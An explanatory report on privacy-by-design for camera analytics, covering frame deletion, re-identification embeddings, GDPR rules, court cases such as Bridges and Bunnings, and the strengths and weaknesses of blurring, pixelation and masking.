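# Privacy by design in camera analytics: deleting frames, avoiding persistent identifiers and limiting image retention

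## What a camera system stores and who could misuse it

Camera analytics uses computer vision software to turn video into information an organisation can use, such as how many people came through a door, how long a queue is, or whether a lorry has stopped where it shouldn't. Most of these jobs don't require knowing who anyone is, but the software still starts with images of people's faces, clothes and companions, and someone has to decide what happens to those images afterwards. Privacy by design means making that decision while the system is being designed, so that it keeps as little information about people as its job allows.

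A hypothetical camera above a shop entrance runs day and night at 15 frames a second, producing 15 × 86,400 = 1,296,000 frames a day. If 5,000 people pass it each day and each stays in view for 8 seconds, each person appears in 8 × 15 = 120 frames. Software that misses nobody would therefore detect a person 5,000 × 120 = 600,000 times a day, or about 0.46 times per frame, so more than half the frames must show nobody. If the shop keeps 30 days of video, its archive holds 150,000 person-visits, where a person-visit is one person passing the camera once. A regular who comes in every day accounts for 30 of them.

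### From image to count

When a woman in a yellow raincoat enters a shop at 10:42, the camera captures a raw frame, which is a full image that software has not yet altered. It shows her face, her raincoat, the child beside her, and perhaps a passer-by on the pavement who never meant to come in.

An object detector, a neural network that finds things of certain classes, scans the frame and outputs detections. Each detection is a short record containing a box in pixel coordinates, a class label such as "person" and a confidence score such as 0.93. The record has no image in it, but the software can also cut out the part of the frame inside the box, and this crop is a small picture of the woman.

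Some systems then pass the crop through a second network, which computes an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images get similar lists. Engineers build these networks for re-identification, which means matching images of the same person from different times or cameras, without necessarily knowing the person's name. Training makes the lists from one person's images more alike and the lists from different people's images less alike (Balasubramanian, 2026, *Person Re-ID in 2025*). The network used in *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) turns a crop of 256 by 128 pixels into 2,048 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. One embedding for each of the 150,000 person-visits would take up roughly 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

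A tracker links detections from successive frames. If a box appears in almost exactly the same place as one from a fifteenth of a second earlier, the tracker treats both as one object and gives them the same track identifier, say 4417. The woman keeps that number while she stays in view, but gets a new one if she comes back at noon.

When track 4417 crosses a line across the doorway, the system writes an event record showing that one person went in at 10:42:09. At 11:00 it adds up the hour's event records and stores an aggregate count, for example 412 entries.

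| Stage | What exists | Number per day in the example | What it allows by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frame | Full image | 1,296,000 | Recognising a person |
| Detection | Box, class, confidence score | 600,000 | Very little |
| Crop | Image of one person | Up to 600,000 | Recognising a person |
| Embedding | List of numbers | Up to 600,000 | Linking visits across days and cameras |
| Track | Boxes that share a track identifier | 5,000 | Linking detections within one visit |
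| Event record | Time, place, direction | 5,000 | Comparison with other timed records |
| Aggregate count | Hourly total | 24 | Usually nothing about one person |

A simple people counter can go from frame to detection to track to event to count without saving crops or computing embeddings. Much of privacy engineering consists of recognizing that these steps are optional.

Treating the stages differently is an old idea. *Blinkering Surveillance* (Senior, Pankanti and colleagues, 2003), an IBM report, proposed a video console that would show each user only the layer they needed. Police with a court order could see the original video, security guards a version with identities obscured, and a lift's control computer only the number of people waiting at the doors. The report also pointed out that raw video is unwieldy, and that searchable data extracted from it can outlive the video itself. The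 unwieldiness was a real protection in 2003 but is a weak one now. Anyone who holds the frames can run the rest of the pipeline on them at any time, with a better network than the shop had when it recorded them, so keeping raw frames in effect means keeping every later stage too.

### Identifying a person and linking two records

Identifying somebody, in the everyday sense, means attaching a record to a known person. Linking means recognising that two records are about the same person, whether or not anyone knows who that is, and linkability is the degree to which someone can do this. Raw frames and crops allow identification because an acquaintance or a face recognition program can name the person in them. An embedding allows linking even though it contains no name or viewable picture, so it can act as a persistent identifier, a value that stays the same for a person across visits, days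 or cameras. A track identifier links only the detections from one pass through the door.

Senior and colleagues classified surveillance systems by how they identify people. An "absolute ID" system matches people to named entries in a database. A "relative ID" system recognises people it has seen before but has no other information about them. The researchers warned that someone can later convert a relative system with a strong identifier into an absolute one.

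Suppose a shop has stored an embedding for every visit, and one woman has come in 19 times this month. On her twentieth visit she uses a loyalty card at the till, and someone matches the time of the sale to the camera's records. If those records are linkable, that one match puts her name on all 20 visits instead of just one. Linkability therefore matters even in a camera system that never stores a name.

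EU regulators go further and count some linking as identification. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. The consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they could be treated differently, even if their name is unknown. The draft's example is live CCTV of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, which is enough to identify that person.

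The same draft defines a record as all the values known to relate to one individual, and notes that larger records are more likely to be unique. A single visit to a shop is a small record, much like the next shopper's, but linking twenty visits creates a large one, and probably no other customer came in at those same twenty times. The draft therefore makes linking one of its three tests for anonymous data, along with isolating a unique record and inferring something about a particular person. According to the law firm William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, data passes the linking test if nobody can link a record "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same individual's record in a different dataset. Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but the organisation must examine it more closely.

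EU guidelines on video devices, as quoted by Out-Law News, treat a system as biometric identification if it stores templates (numerical descriptions of people's physical characteristics) to recognise returning visitors. A billboard that only estimates a passer-by's age and gender, without generating templates, is not processing biometric data. According to the EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), biometric processing often needs explicit consent. A hotel that wants its cameras to recognise VIP guests must get consent from everyone whose biometric data the cameras would capture, including people who are only walking past.

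### Rank-1, the usual measure of linkability

Researchers who build re-identification systems score them with a number called Rank-1. They take a query image of a person, compare its embedding with those of a large gallery of images, and sort the gallery by similarity. Rank-1 is the share of queries for which the image at the top shows the right person:

$$\text{Rank-1} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y_{\text{top}(q)} = y_q\,\right]$$

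$Q$ is the set of queries, $y_q$ is the person in query $q$, $y_{\text{top}(q)}$ is the person in the best match, and the bracket equals 1 when these are the same person and 0 otherwise.

The most common test set, Market-1501, is close to the shop example. It has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras in front of a supermarket, according to *Person Re-Identification System at Semantic Level based on Pedestrian Attributes Ontology* (2025). Fauzan and colleagues ran 3,368 queries against a gallery of 15,913 images, using ResNet-50, a fairly ordinary network design. The top-ranked image showed the right person in 94.3% of queries (the Rank-1 score), whereas guessing would be right in roughly one query in a thousand. The test ignores gallery images of the person from the query's own camera, so each correct match linked images from two different cameras.

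For privacy, the lower the Rank-1 score after a protective measure, the better. However, every query in the test has a correct match somewhere in the gallery, which a real attacker cannot count on. More important, a low score may only show that the attacking network was poor. Balasubramanian found that a small network called OSNet scored 83.57% on Market-1501 but 3.37% on MSMT17, a test set with different cameras. These figures are mean average precision, which is stricter than Rank-1 because it takes in all the correct matches, not just the top one. A larger model, CLIP-ReID, scored 66.22% on MSMT17, where it had trained, and still 50.59% on Market-1501. So a privacy measure that defeats OSNet on unfamiliar cameras has not been shown to defeat a stronger network, and a shop's own archive is excellent material for training one.

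### Five ways the data does harm

- A breach. Outsiders break in and copy whatever the system has stored, up to 150,000 person-visits in the example.
- A curious insider. Someone with legitimate access looks up an ex-partner, a colleague or a stranger. Senior and colleagues cite research on British CCTV that found operators using the cameras for voyeurism.
- A court or police demand. The shop has to hand over recordings that it made for another reason, about people who had no idea they would end up in a case file.
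- Later use for a new purpose. The shop itself decides that the counting video could also time staff breaks. The EDPB names employee monitoring and marketing as the sort of unexpected use that organisations must guard against.
- An attacker who controls the live camera. This person sees raw frames as the sensor produces them, however little the system stores.

The EDPB lists similar potential misusers in its anonymisation draft, including rogue employees, law enforcement, cybercriminals and unethical companies. It also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to identify people. Motives are hard to assess and they change, and people can identify someone by accident.

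Breaches, misuse by insiders, legal demands and reuse for new purposes all depend on stored data, so deleting it reduces the risk from each. Deletion helps much less against an attacker who gains access to the live feed. That attacker can't see deleted footage from the weeks before the break-in, but can still watch everyone who passes the camera afterward.

### Privacy by design and the two GDPR rules

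Ann Cavoukian developed the privacy by design framework while serving as Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. *Privacy by Design* sets out seven principles, among them preventing harm instead of repairing it and making the most protective setting the default. Under data minimisation, the most important clause for cameras is that designers should keep identifiability, observability and linkability as low as possible. Cavoukian thus treats linkability as a separate problem from names. She also holds that trade-offs between privacy and function are often unnecessary. A people counter is about the best case for that claim, since a shop using one wants a number and has no use for the faces.

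The seven principles of privacy by design do not specify how to build a system. In *Privacy Design Strategies*, Hoepman (2022) argues that the law also gives designers little concrete guidance, and offers eight strategies to fill the gap. Four concern the organisation: inform, control, enforce and demonstrate. The other four concern the data, and each can be applied to a camera at a shop door. "Separate" means analysing the images on an edge device, a computer in or near the camera, and sending them nowhere else. "Abstract" means releasing hourly totals instead of individual events. "Hide" means encrypting the remaining data and making it unlinkable. "Minimise" means processing as little personal data as possible.

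Of Hoepman's privacy design strategies, Minimise does the most to prevent misuse, because nobody can steal, subpoena or repurpose data that does not exist. Hoepman divides it into four tactics. Select means deciding in advance what is relevant and processing only that, for instance by pointing the camera at the doorway and away from the pavement. Exclude means refusing irrelevant data or discarding it immediately if it arrives, as a system does when it deletes each frame after analysis. Strip means removing each item of data as soon as it is no longer needed. Destroy means erasing data so that nobody can recover it, even from backups.

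European law makes part of this mandatory. Most of these designs respond to two rules in Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e), lets an organisation keep data in a form that permits identification only as long as those purposes require, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics.

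Both rules depend on the purpose the shop states. If the purpose is to count entries per hour, the shop needs only 24 numbers a day and would struggle to justify 600,000 crops. Some recording is easier to defend when the purpose is to catch thieves. The EDPB wants the purpose to be specific and regards "property protection" as too vague.

The storage limitation rule covers data that permits identification, so the shop can comply by deleting the video or by turning it into something that identifies nobody. The EDPB says expressly that anonymisation does nothing for storage limitation unless the original is deleted. A shop that has hourly totals but forgot to delete a month of video is still responsible for footage of 150,000 person-visits, and Article 5(2) requires the shop to be able to demonstrate compliance.

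## Analysing frames in memory and discarding them at once

A shop that wants only an hourly count can analyse each raw frame in working memory and discard it without writing an image to disk. This affects the rest of the pipeline very little, because the detector needs the pixels only once, the tracker can work from the detector's boxes, and the counter needs only the tracks.

### One frame's path through a prototype

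Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring*, describe a system that works this way. They built it at FH JOANNEUM, a university of applied sciences in Graz, Austria, from a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer) and a Hailo-8L, an add-on chip that runs neural networks. The system watches a scene and sends a human operator short written alerts. Each frame takes the following path:

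1. The camera delivers a raw frame of 2028 by 1520 pixels. The program crops it to the centre and shrinks it to 640 by 640.
2. The Hailo chip runs a small object detector, YOLOv5n-seg, which takes 65 milliseconds on average and returns detections. The network also outlines each object, but the program discards the outlines.
3. The program releases the pixel buffer, the block of memory that held the frame. Labels, confidence scores and box coordinates stay in memory until the program has finished with that frame.
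4. A trigger compares the frame's labels with those of the previous frame. It creates an event when the first person appears, when the last one leaves, when the number of people changes, or when some other kind of object appears or disappears. The same event cannot recur within five seconds.
5. The program sends the event to Phi-3 Mini, a language model running on the same board. The model receives a time, an event type, a label and a short description, and takes about 43 seconds to write something like "One individual has entered the monitored area." Only this text may leave the device.

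Without the Hailo chip, detection took about 2,000 milliseconds per frame. That difference matters more here than in a system that records, because a system that keeps no video can't work through a backlog at night. The shop camera produces a frame every 67 milliseconds, so a detector that takes 65 can just about keep up. The same paper also gives 85 to 150 milliseconds under normal operating conditions, which would mean analysing between 7 and 12 of every 15 frames. That is still enough, since a shopper in view for 8 seconds would appear in more than 50 analysed frames. At 2,000 milliseconds she would appear in four, and a tracker that matches boxes by position would probably lose her between them.

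Crowds slow some of these systems. In *A Privacy Preserving System for AI-assisted Video Analytics*, Lachner, Rausch and Dustdar tested a system at TU Wien in Vienna that counts people without face masks and never transmits the video. It ran a face detector and then a mask detector, and its frame rate fell sharply as more people came into view. A shop using such a system would get less accurate counts at its busiest hour and could not go back to count the people it missed, so it would have to buy hardware fast enough for that hour.

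The language model is too slow for a shop door with 5,000 visitors a day. It takes 43 seconds to write each alert, so it could write only about 2,000 a day, and the program silently drops events once two are waiting. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues suggest a fixed text template where alerts must arrive within a second. The trigger also wouldn't give the shop a count, because if one shopper walks out of view just as another walks in, the number of people stays the same and no event occurs. A people counter would keep steps 1 to 3 and replace the rest with a tracker and a counting line across the doorway.

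### Who can move the boundary

Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues argue that the structure of their system, rather than a policy, guarantees privacy, because no pixel data exists at the stage that transmits anything. This is true of the program as they wrote it. But they also call the boundary "software-enforced", and the frame sits in an ordinary computer's memory for 65 milliseconds. Anyone who can update the software, whether the vendor, the shop's IT contractor or an intruder, could add one line of code to save the frame before its release, and the counts would stay the same.

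The TU Wien design has a similar gap. Applications can query only labelled results, such as the number of people without masks, and cannot reach the camera unit. But one of the computers beside the camera can also store video "if needed", so the promise to discard frames holds only if nobody chooses to store them.

### Copies that outlive the frame

When a program releases a buffer, it only marks the memory as free, and the pixels stay until something overwrites them. With a live camera this normally takes a fraction of a second, because camera drivers tend to reuse a handful of buffers in rotation, but other copies of the frame can last much longer.

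- Decoder memory. Many network cameras send compressed video, in which most frames record only the changes from earlier ones, so the decoder has to hold on to earlier frames. H.264, a common format, allows up to 16 of them, or about a second of the shop's video.
- Graphics memory. A computer with a graphics card copies each frame to the card for the detector. Machine learning libraries often hold freed graphics memory in reserve without clearing it.
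- Swap space. When working memory runs short, the operating system moves some of it to disk, and a frame can go with it and stay there for weeks. The prototype has 16 gigabytes and uses under 4, so this is unlikely. On a 4-gigabyte board the language model alone would take nearly everything. Administrators can switch swap off, or encrypt it with a key that the device loses at every restart.
- Crash dumps. When a program fails, the operating system may save the program's memory to a file for the developers, including whatever frame it was analysing. Some crash reporters then upload the file to the vendor.
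- Debug logs. Developers often save the frames that a detector got wrong, and the setting can survive into the live system. The prototype's own log contains only text, though a list of alerts is still a rough diary of when people came and went.
- Live preview. The prototype's screen shows the camera feed with boxes drawn on it, next to the event log. Anyone in the room can watch it or photograph it. The published paper reproduces this display, fortunately with a teddy bear in front of the camera.

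Swap and crash dumps need particular attention because the operating system writes them. Frames can reach the disk this way even if the counting program has no instruction to save an image, so reviewing that program's code cannot rule out stored frames.

### Sensors that can output detections alone

Analysing the image inside the sensor can avoid most of these copies, because the image need not reach the computer. Sony (2020) announced two image sensors with built-in AI processing, including the IMX500, and described them as the first of their kind. The chip that captures the pixels sits on a second chip, which has its own processor and memory for running a neural network. The second chip can output the results, such as a list of detections, without the image, so the computer has no frame to decode, swap to disk or include in a memory dump.

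This protection depends on the sensor's output setting, however. According to Sony's announcement, published by Exibart Street as *Sony to Release World's First Intelligent Vision Sensors with Built-in AI Processing*, users can choose the output format, including full images. The FH JOANNEUM prototype's camera contains an IMX500, but the researchers took full images from the sensor and left its built-in network unused because the Hailo chip has far more computing power and could run a larger detector. A shop that relies on the sensor for privacy therefore has to know who can change its output format. If the connected computer can do so with a command, an intruder on that computer can too.

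### How an outsider could check

A customer, a regulator or a shop that doubts the device discards its frames would usually start by checking the code. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues describe their architecture as open source, so a reviewer can search it for anything that saves or sends pixels. The reviewer also has to check the libraries and the operating system's settings for swap and crash dumps. Even then, the review covers only the published program, and the device may be running a different one.

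Network monitoring checks what the device itself sends. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its volume. If an event record takes 100 bytes, the shop's 5,000 daily records come to half a megabyte, whereas continuous video at 2 megabits a second would be obvious at about 21.6 gigabytes a day. One small crop per visitor, at 10 kilobytes each, would add up to 50 megabytes, which stands out if the device should send only event records or hourly totals. A single picture of one person would be easy to hide, and network monitoring cannot detect images that the device stores for someone to collect by hand.

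Remote attestation checks which program a device is running. A security chip in the device records a fingerprint (a short number computed from the code) of each piece of software as it loads. A checker sends the device a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old response. The checker then compares the fingerprints with those of the version that reviewers examined. The prototype's listed hardware includes no such chip. Attestation also does not detect flaws in the reviewed version, so an intruder who exploits one after start-up may go unnoticed.

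None of these checks would find a second recorder on the same feed. South Wales Police had one in the live facial recognition trial that led to the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The face-matching software immediately deleted unmatched faces and all the numerical templates it had computed from faces, but the police kept the CCTV recordings from the deployments for 31 days, their standard retention period. Anyone with access to those recordings and the software could have recomputed the templates.

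### The threats that remain

If the shop's system works as intended and leaves no stray copies, a thief who breaks in finds no old images. A rough formula shows how much this is worth. Let $N$ be the number of person-visits a day, $R$ the number of days of video in storage, and $T$ the number of days an intruder goes unnoticed while watching the live feed. The number of person-visits exposed is then

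$$E = N\,(R + T)$$

With 5,000 visits a day and a 30-day archive, an intruder who stays a week exposes 5,000 × 37 = 185,000 person-visits. Discarding frames at once sets $R$ to practically zero and leaves 35,000, a cut of 81%. If the intruder stays for 90 days, the total falls only from 600,000 to 450,000, a cut of 25%. Discarding frames helps most against someone who gets in, copies what is there and leaves. Against a patient attacker with access to the live camera, the shop needs ordinary security and quick detection.

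Discarding frames at once also leaves no old video for courts to obtain, insiders to search or anyone to put to new uses. A curious employee can still watch the preview screen, though, and the shop can change the software at any time, for example to start timing staff breaks.

Discarding a frame does not delete the data the system has already extracted from it. Event records still contain details such as the time someone entered, for example 10:42:09. If the system also stores embeddings, most of the risk of linking records to the same person remains. The Canadian shopping-centre company Cadillac Fairview kept embeddings of faces after deleting the images.

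### What nobody can check afterwards

Mistakes are hard to investigate when the system keeps no images. If it reports 412 entries between ten and eleven and the staff are sure it was nearer 350, there is no video to replay. They can't tell from the count alone whether a tree's reflection in the glass door is adding visitors or the detector is missing small children.

Deleting frames at once also makes complaints hard to check. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police cameras had captured him twice, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once at a protest. The police could not check whether they had recorded his image on either day or whether the software had processed his face, and for practical reasons they accepted his account. A shop might not do the same for someone complaining about its people counter or alarm.

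The Bridges case also shows how deletion can hide bias. A police officer reviewed 290 alerts from the trial and found 82 correct and 208 false. Of the false alerts, 98.5% concerned people he classed as "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no sign of bias. But the Court of Appeal pointed out that he did not know the race or sex of all the people whose faces the software had scanned and deleted, so nobody could check for bias.

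The arithmetic supports the judges. By the officer's percentage, about three of the 208 false alerts were for people who were not white. If those people made up 5% of the crowd, the software was only about a quarter as likely to wrongly flag one of them as to wrongly flag a white person. If they made up 0.5%, it was almost three times as likely. The alerts are consistent with both cases, and the police could not work out the actual share of the crowd because the faces had been deleted. The judges accepted this, since deletion was a safeguard, but held that the software still needed testing.

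A system that discards frames at once can be tested without keeping images of customers. A vendor can test the detector on footage of volunteers, and a shop can have someone count people at the door with a clicker for a few hours and compare the totals. These methods are good at finding regular errors but poor at explaining an unusual count on a single day, so some operators keep a small sample of images for checking.

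### Whether milliseconds count in law

An organisation might hope that privacy law does not apply to images it keeps for only a few milliseconds. Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, tested a version of that idea. Pointon Partners' *To Scan or Not to Scan* reports that the company used facial recognition in up to 62 stores between 2018 and 2021. The system compared the faces of people entering with a database of people whom Bunnings linked to violence, theft or other serious misconduct. When it found no match, it deleted the data, on average 4.17 milliseconds after the footage entered the system, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That is about a sixteenth of the time the Graz prototype spends on detection.

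Bunnings argued that the recognition system did not "collect" information about people who were not in its database. It said the CCTV cameras did the collecting, and the recognition software only analysed the images for a moment to decide whether to delete or collect them. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal rejected this argument on 4 February 2026. It found that the cameras were an integral part of the recognition system, and that the server had to hold each person's information in its working memory, however briefly, before it could look for a match. The tribunal accepted that there is "no minimum temporal threshold for collection", but Gilbert + Tobin note that Bunnings had conceded this point, so the tribunal never heard a full argument for a minimum time. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*, the tribunal treated converting faces into lists of numbers as another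 form of collection.

Bunnings nonetheless won the main issue. Australian law normally requires consent before an organisation collects biometric information for identification, but makes an exception where the organisation reasonably believes the collection is necessary to act against suspected unlawful activity. The tribunal found that Bunnings met this test, given its serious trouble with repeat offenders and its very large stores that sell axes and drills. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide from the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), lists the brief storage of 4.17 milliseconds among the features that made the intrusion proportionate. Mallesons' *Proceed with caution* adds that matching in temporary memory limited the risk of a cyber-attack.

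The tribunal upheld the regulator's findings on openness. A notice at the entrance mentioned video surveillance but not facial recognition, the privacy policy didn't mention facial recognition either, and Bunnings had never carried out a formal risk assessment. The OAIC now tells organisations to take reasonable steps to notify everyone whose face a facial recognition system captures, including people whose data it deletes straight away. The Privacy Commissioner did not appeal, but warned retailers in the *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". A similar dispute over the retailer Kmart is due to be heard in early 2027.

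British judges reached the same conclusion on timing under human rights law. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2019), the police argued that near-instant processing which no human sees was too slight to engage the right to private life. The High Court disagreed, holding that it was enough for a system to capture, store and process biometric data "even momentarily". Deka Chambers' *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police* (2020) explains that the police had accepted this by the time of the appeal, so the appeal judges did not have to decide it.

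The Court of Appeal ruled against the police because their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It still described the automatic deletion of unmatched faces as "crucial". The judges hoped that future rules would require this deletion, which the existing policy only described. The same concern applies to any system whose privacy depends on software, because describing how a program works now does not oblige anyone to keep it working that way.

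In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that police number-plate scanners interfere with people's rights if the police do not promptly check the plates against their wanted lists and delete them. Under that ruling, scanners that deleted plates at once could avoid interfering with rights. The court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), a case about Bavaria, expressly departed from this and held that recording a plate is an interference even when the check finds nothing and the police delete the data immediately.

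For a people counter, the Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning matters more than the result. An interference requires the authorities to have a specific interest in the records concerned, and the court found such an interest wherever police check whether a particular person or object is on a wanted list. Police check every driver this way, including those without a match. The court assessed the seriousness of the interference separately. It considered the interference less serious because plates are less personal than faces and drivers without a match suffer no consequences, but more serious because many people are affected and the checks are secret.

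The German ruling concerns police powers, so a shop with a people counter still has to comply with the GDPR, even if the counter might not interfere with anyone's rights on the ruling's reasoning because it isn't looking for anybody. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, and its examples include both collection and erasure. Holding a frame that shows a recognisable shopper in memory for 65 milliseconds almost certainly counts as processing, so the shop needs a lawful basis for the camera and a notice at the door.

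## Lowering resolution, blurring, masking and replacing people in images that are kept

Some systems have to keep or send pictures because a person must look at them, for example an operator confirming that somebody has fallen or staff checking a detector's mistakes. These systems can alter the pictures first. Nearly all the common alterations fit one formula:

$$X' = X \odot (1 - M) + f(X) \odot M$$

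$X$ is the raw frame and $X'$ is the altered one. The mask $M$ is a grid with a 1 for each pixel to change and a 0 for every other pixel, and $f$ is the change applied to those pixels. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

- Downsampling shrinks the whole frame, so $M$ is 1 everywhere. Fine detail such as small print and facial features goes first, while clothes, build and companions stay visible.
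- Face blur changes only the face.
- Whole-body blur softens the face, hair and clothing patterns but keeps the main colours and the movement.
- A grey mask paints the person one flat colour. The outline, position and movement remain.
- Synthetic replacement paints an invented person over the real one, usually in the same pose.

The crop must be altered before anything else reads it, because blurring the stored picture does not change an embedding already computed from the original. That embedding can reveal a good deal about the image.

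### Shrinking the whole frame

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counted vehicles and pedestrians in images from public traffic cameras to see how movement in cities was changing. It needed only totals, but a few dozen of the images it collected each day might show a legible number plate. *Ensuring privacy using downsampling of streamed images*, by the ONS's Data Science Campus, which ran the project, describes the solution. The most common image width was 440 pixels, and the team had found no legible plates in images that narrow, so it made 440 the limit. The software loads each image into memory, shrinks it to 440 pixels wide if it is wider, and discards the original before the detector runs. A 1,920 by 1,080 image loses about 94% of its pixels.

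To see how shrinking the images affected the counts, the team picked a day for each region when most cameras were working, took the cameras that supplied wide images, and ran the detector on both versions. The correlation between the counts before and after was 0.96 for cars, 0.87 for vans, 0.86 for buses, 0.86 for people and cyclists, and 0.80 for trucks. Correlation does not measure whether the level is right, since a detector that missed exactly a fifth of the pedestrians every hour would still have a correlation of 1. The counts after shrinking tended to be slightly lower. That hardly matters for the ONS, which was following trends, but a shop that wants to know how many people are inside would have to correct for it.

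The 440-pixel limit is based on those cameras, and a plate closer to the lens could still be readable at that width. The ONS also used images that anyone could download, so shrinking them protected only its own copy.

Suppose the shop's entrance camera produces frames 1,920 pixels wide that cover four metres of doorway. People's pupils are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so the woman in the yellow raincoat has about 30 pixels between hers, or 7 if the frame is shrunk to 440 pixels wide. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) tested how well people recognise faces at low resolution in *Peepers & Pixels*. Accuracy was 50.7% with 10 pixels between the pupils and 35.9% with 5, both at or below chance, yet participants' confidence was 77% and 70.7% respectively. A guard looking at the shrunken pictures would therefore probably fail to recognise a stranger's face, and might feel sure about the wrong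 person.

Shrinking the image does much less to hide the rest of her. She would still be about 180 pixels tall, which is plenty for a person detector, and her raincoat would still be yellow. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) leave faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels unblurred in street video because strangers cannot recognise them, but they warn that acquaintances or recognition software might still do so.

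### Blur, pixelation and solid fill

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The result can look unreadable, but the averaging spreads the information out instead of deleting it, so someone who knows exactly how the image was blurred can work backwards. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta's research lab FAIR did this in *Privacy Blur* (2025). Their program starts from random noise. It blurs the noise exactly as the original software did, compares the result with the blurred picture, and adjusts the noise to reduce the difference, repeating these steps 5,000 times.

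The researchers measured the attack on digits and licence plates, to avoid exposing real people's faces. On 400 lightly blurred plates, an automatic plate reader got 35% of the characters right before the reversal and 88% after it. With a somewhat stronger blur, it got 26% before and 60% after. Pixelation, which divides the region into blocks and gives each block its average colour, resisted the attack far better. On plates reduced to a grid of 4 by 4 blocks, the reader got 24.6% both before and after, close to the 22% it got on a plate reduced to a single flat colour. Many different pictures share the same block averages, so the program cannot determine which was the original. A solid fill keeps none of the region's original image data.

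The attack requires the blurring software, its settings and the mask. A thief who copies the shop's archive, or an employee who browses it, may well find all three on the same computer.

Pixelation hides more when the blocks are larger. When Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a classifier on pixelated house numbers, it read 55% of the digits from a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, against about 20% from a single flat colour. Real mosaics are often finer. *OpenVeil* (Yang and Hostens, 2026) describes a tool for hiding people in farm video that divides the height of the image into about 36 cells. On that grid, a shopper who takes up half the frame's height would cover about 18 rows of coloured blocks, enough to show a yellow coat above dark trousers.

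Blurring faces keeps images at most slightly more useful than filling them in, though blur is popular partly because it looks better and seems to preserve more. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a network to classify everyday photographs, and it got 75.85% right with untouched faces, 75.36% with each face replaced by its average colour, 75.09% with black squares and 74.98% with blurred faces. Pose estimation was more accurate with blur than with black squares, but by less than a point on most measures. A shop that keeps pictures to check a people count loses almost nothing by filling faces in completely.

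A blur light enough to look natural can fail to hide a person's identity, even if nobody tries to reverse it. Buettner and colleagues applied a light blur, with a spread of 4% of the face crop's width, and asked a face recognition network to find each face's original in a gallery. It succeeded for 49.8% of the faces in one dataset and 57.0% in another. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), early studies of workplace video found that a moderate blur could hide who people were while still showing how many there were and what they were doing. But a study of people working from home found that any blur light enough to be useful to colleagues also let them recognise the person from movement and surroundings.

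### People the detector misses

All these methods except downsampling take the mask $M$ from a detector. If the detector misses someone, $M$ is 0 over that person and the formula returns the original pixels. The stored picture then shows that person sharp and recognisable, perhaps in a crowd of blurred people.

Some common blurring tools miss many faces and number plates. Buettner and colleagues hand-labelled 349 faces and 610 plates in 300 frames of street video, and counted each as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of its box. EgoBlur, a freely available tool, protected 42.7% of the faces and 40.7% of the plates at its default setting. Lowering its detection threshold (the minimum confidence score for blurring) from 0.9 to 0.5 raised this to 59.9% and 63.8%, but also raised the number of places it wrongly blurred as faces from 3 to 148. Another tool, deface, protected 96.6% of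 the faces but made 414 wrong blurs. The researchers' own system protected 97.1% of the faces and 93.4% of the plates, on recordings they had also used to tune its thresholds, and did about as well on a separate public dataset.

Face detectors also miss people who aren't facing the camera, and there are many of them in ordinary footage. In Yang and Hostens' barn videos, staff appeared from above, from behind, or with only their boots visible behind a wall. A face detector found faces for only 66 of the 172 people in their 731 test frames. Similarly, a camera over a shop door that faces people coming in records the backs of people going out.

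Whole-body detection finds more people, but lowering the threshold to catch more of them also adds false boxes. Grounding DINO, the detector inside OpenVeil, covered 88 of the 172 people at a threshold of 0.4 and drew a false box in 3.7% of everyday frames. At 0.05 it covered all 172 but drew a false box in every frame. Yang and Hostens get around this by running the detector at 0.05 and using a second network to remove boxes that contain calves and fences. The combination covered all 172 people with false boxes in 3.3% of frames, while the best single detector they compared covered 126 at the same rate. However, one of the two researchers drew the test boxes while checking the system's suggestions, so the test cannot include anyone whom both the system and the reviewer missed.

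Even a small miss rate adds up. The shop's system should detect people 600,000 times a day, so missing 1% would leave 6,000 sharp images of people in each day's archive. If the misses fell at random over the 120 frames in which each shopper appears, the share of shoppers with at least one sharp image would be

$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 70\%$$

In practice, a detector's misses cluster in time, because a child behind a display stand stays hard to see for a second or two. Fewer shoppers would therefore appear in a sharp image than if misses were independent, but those who did would appear in several.

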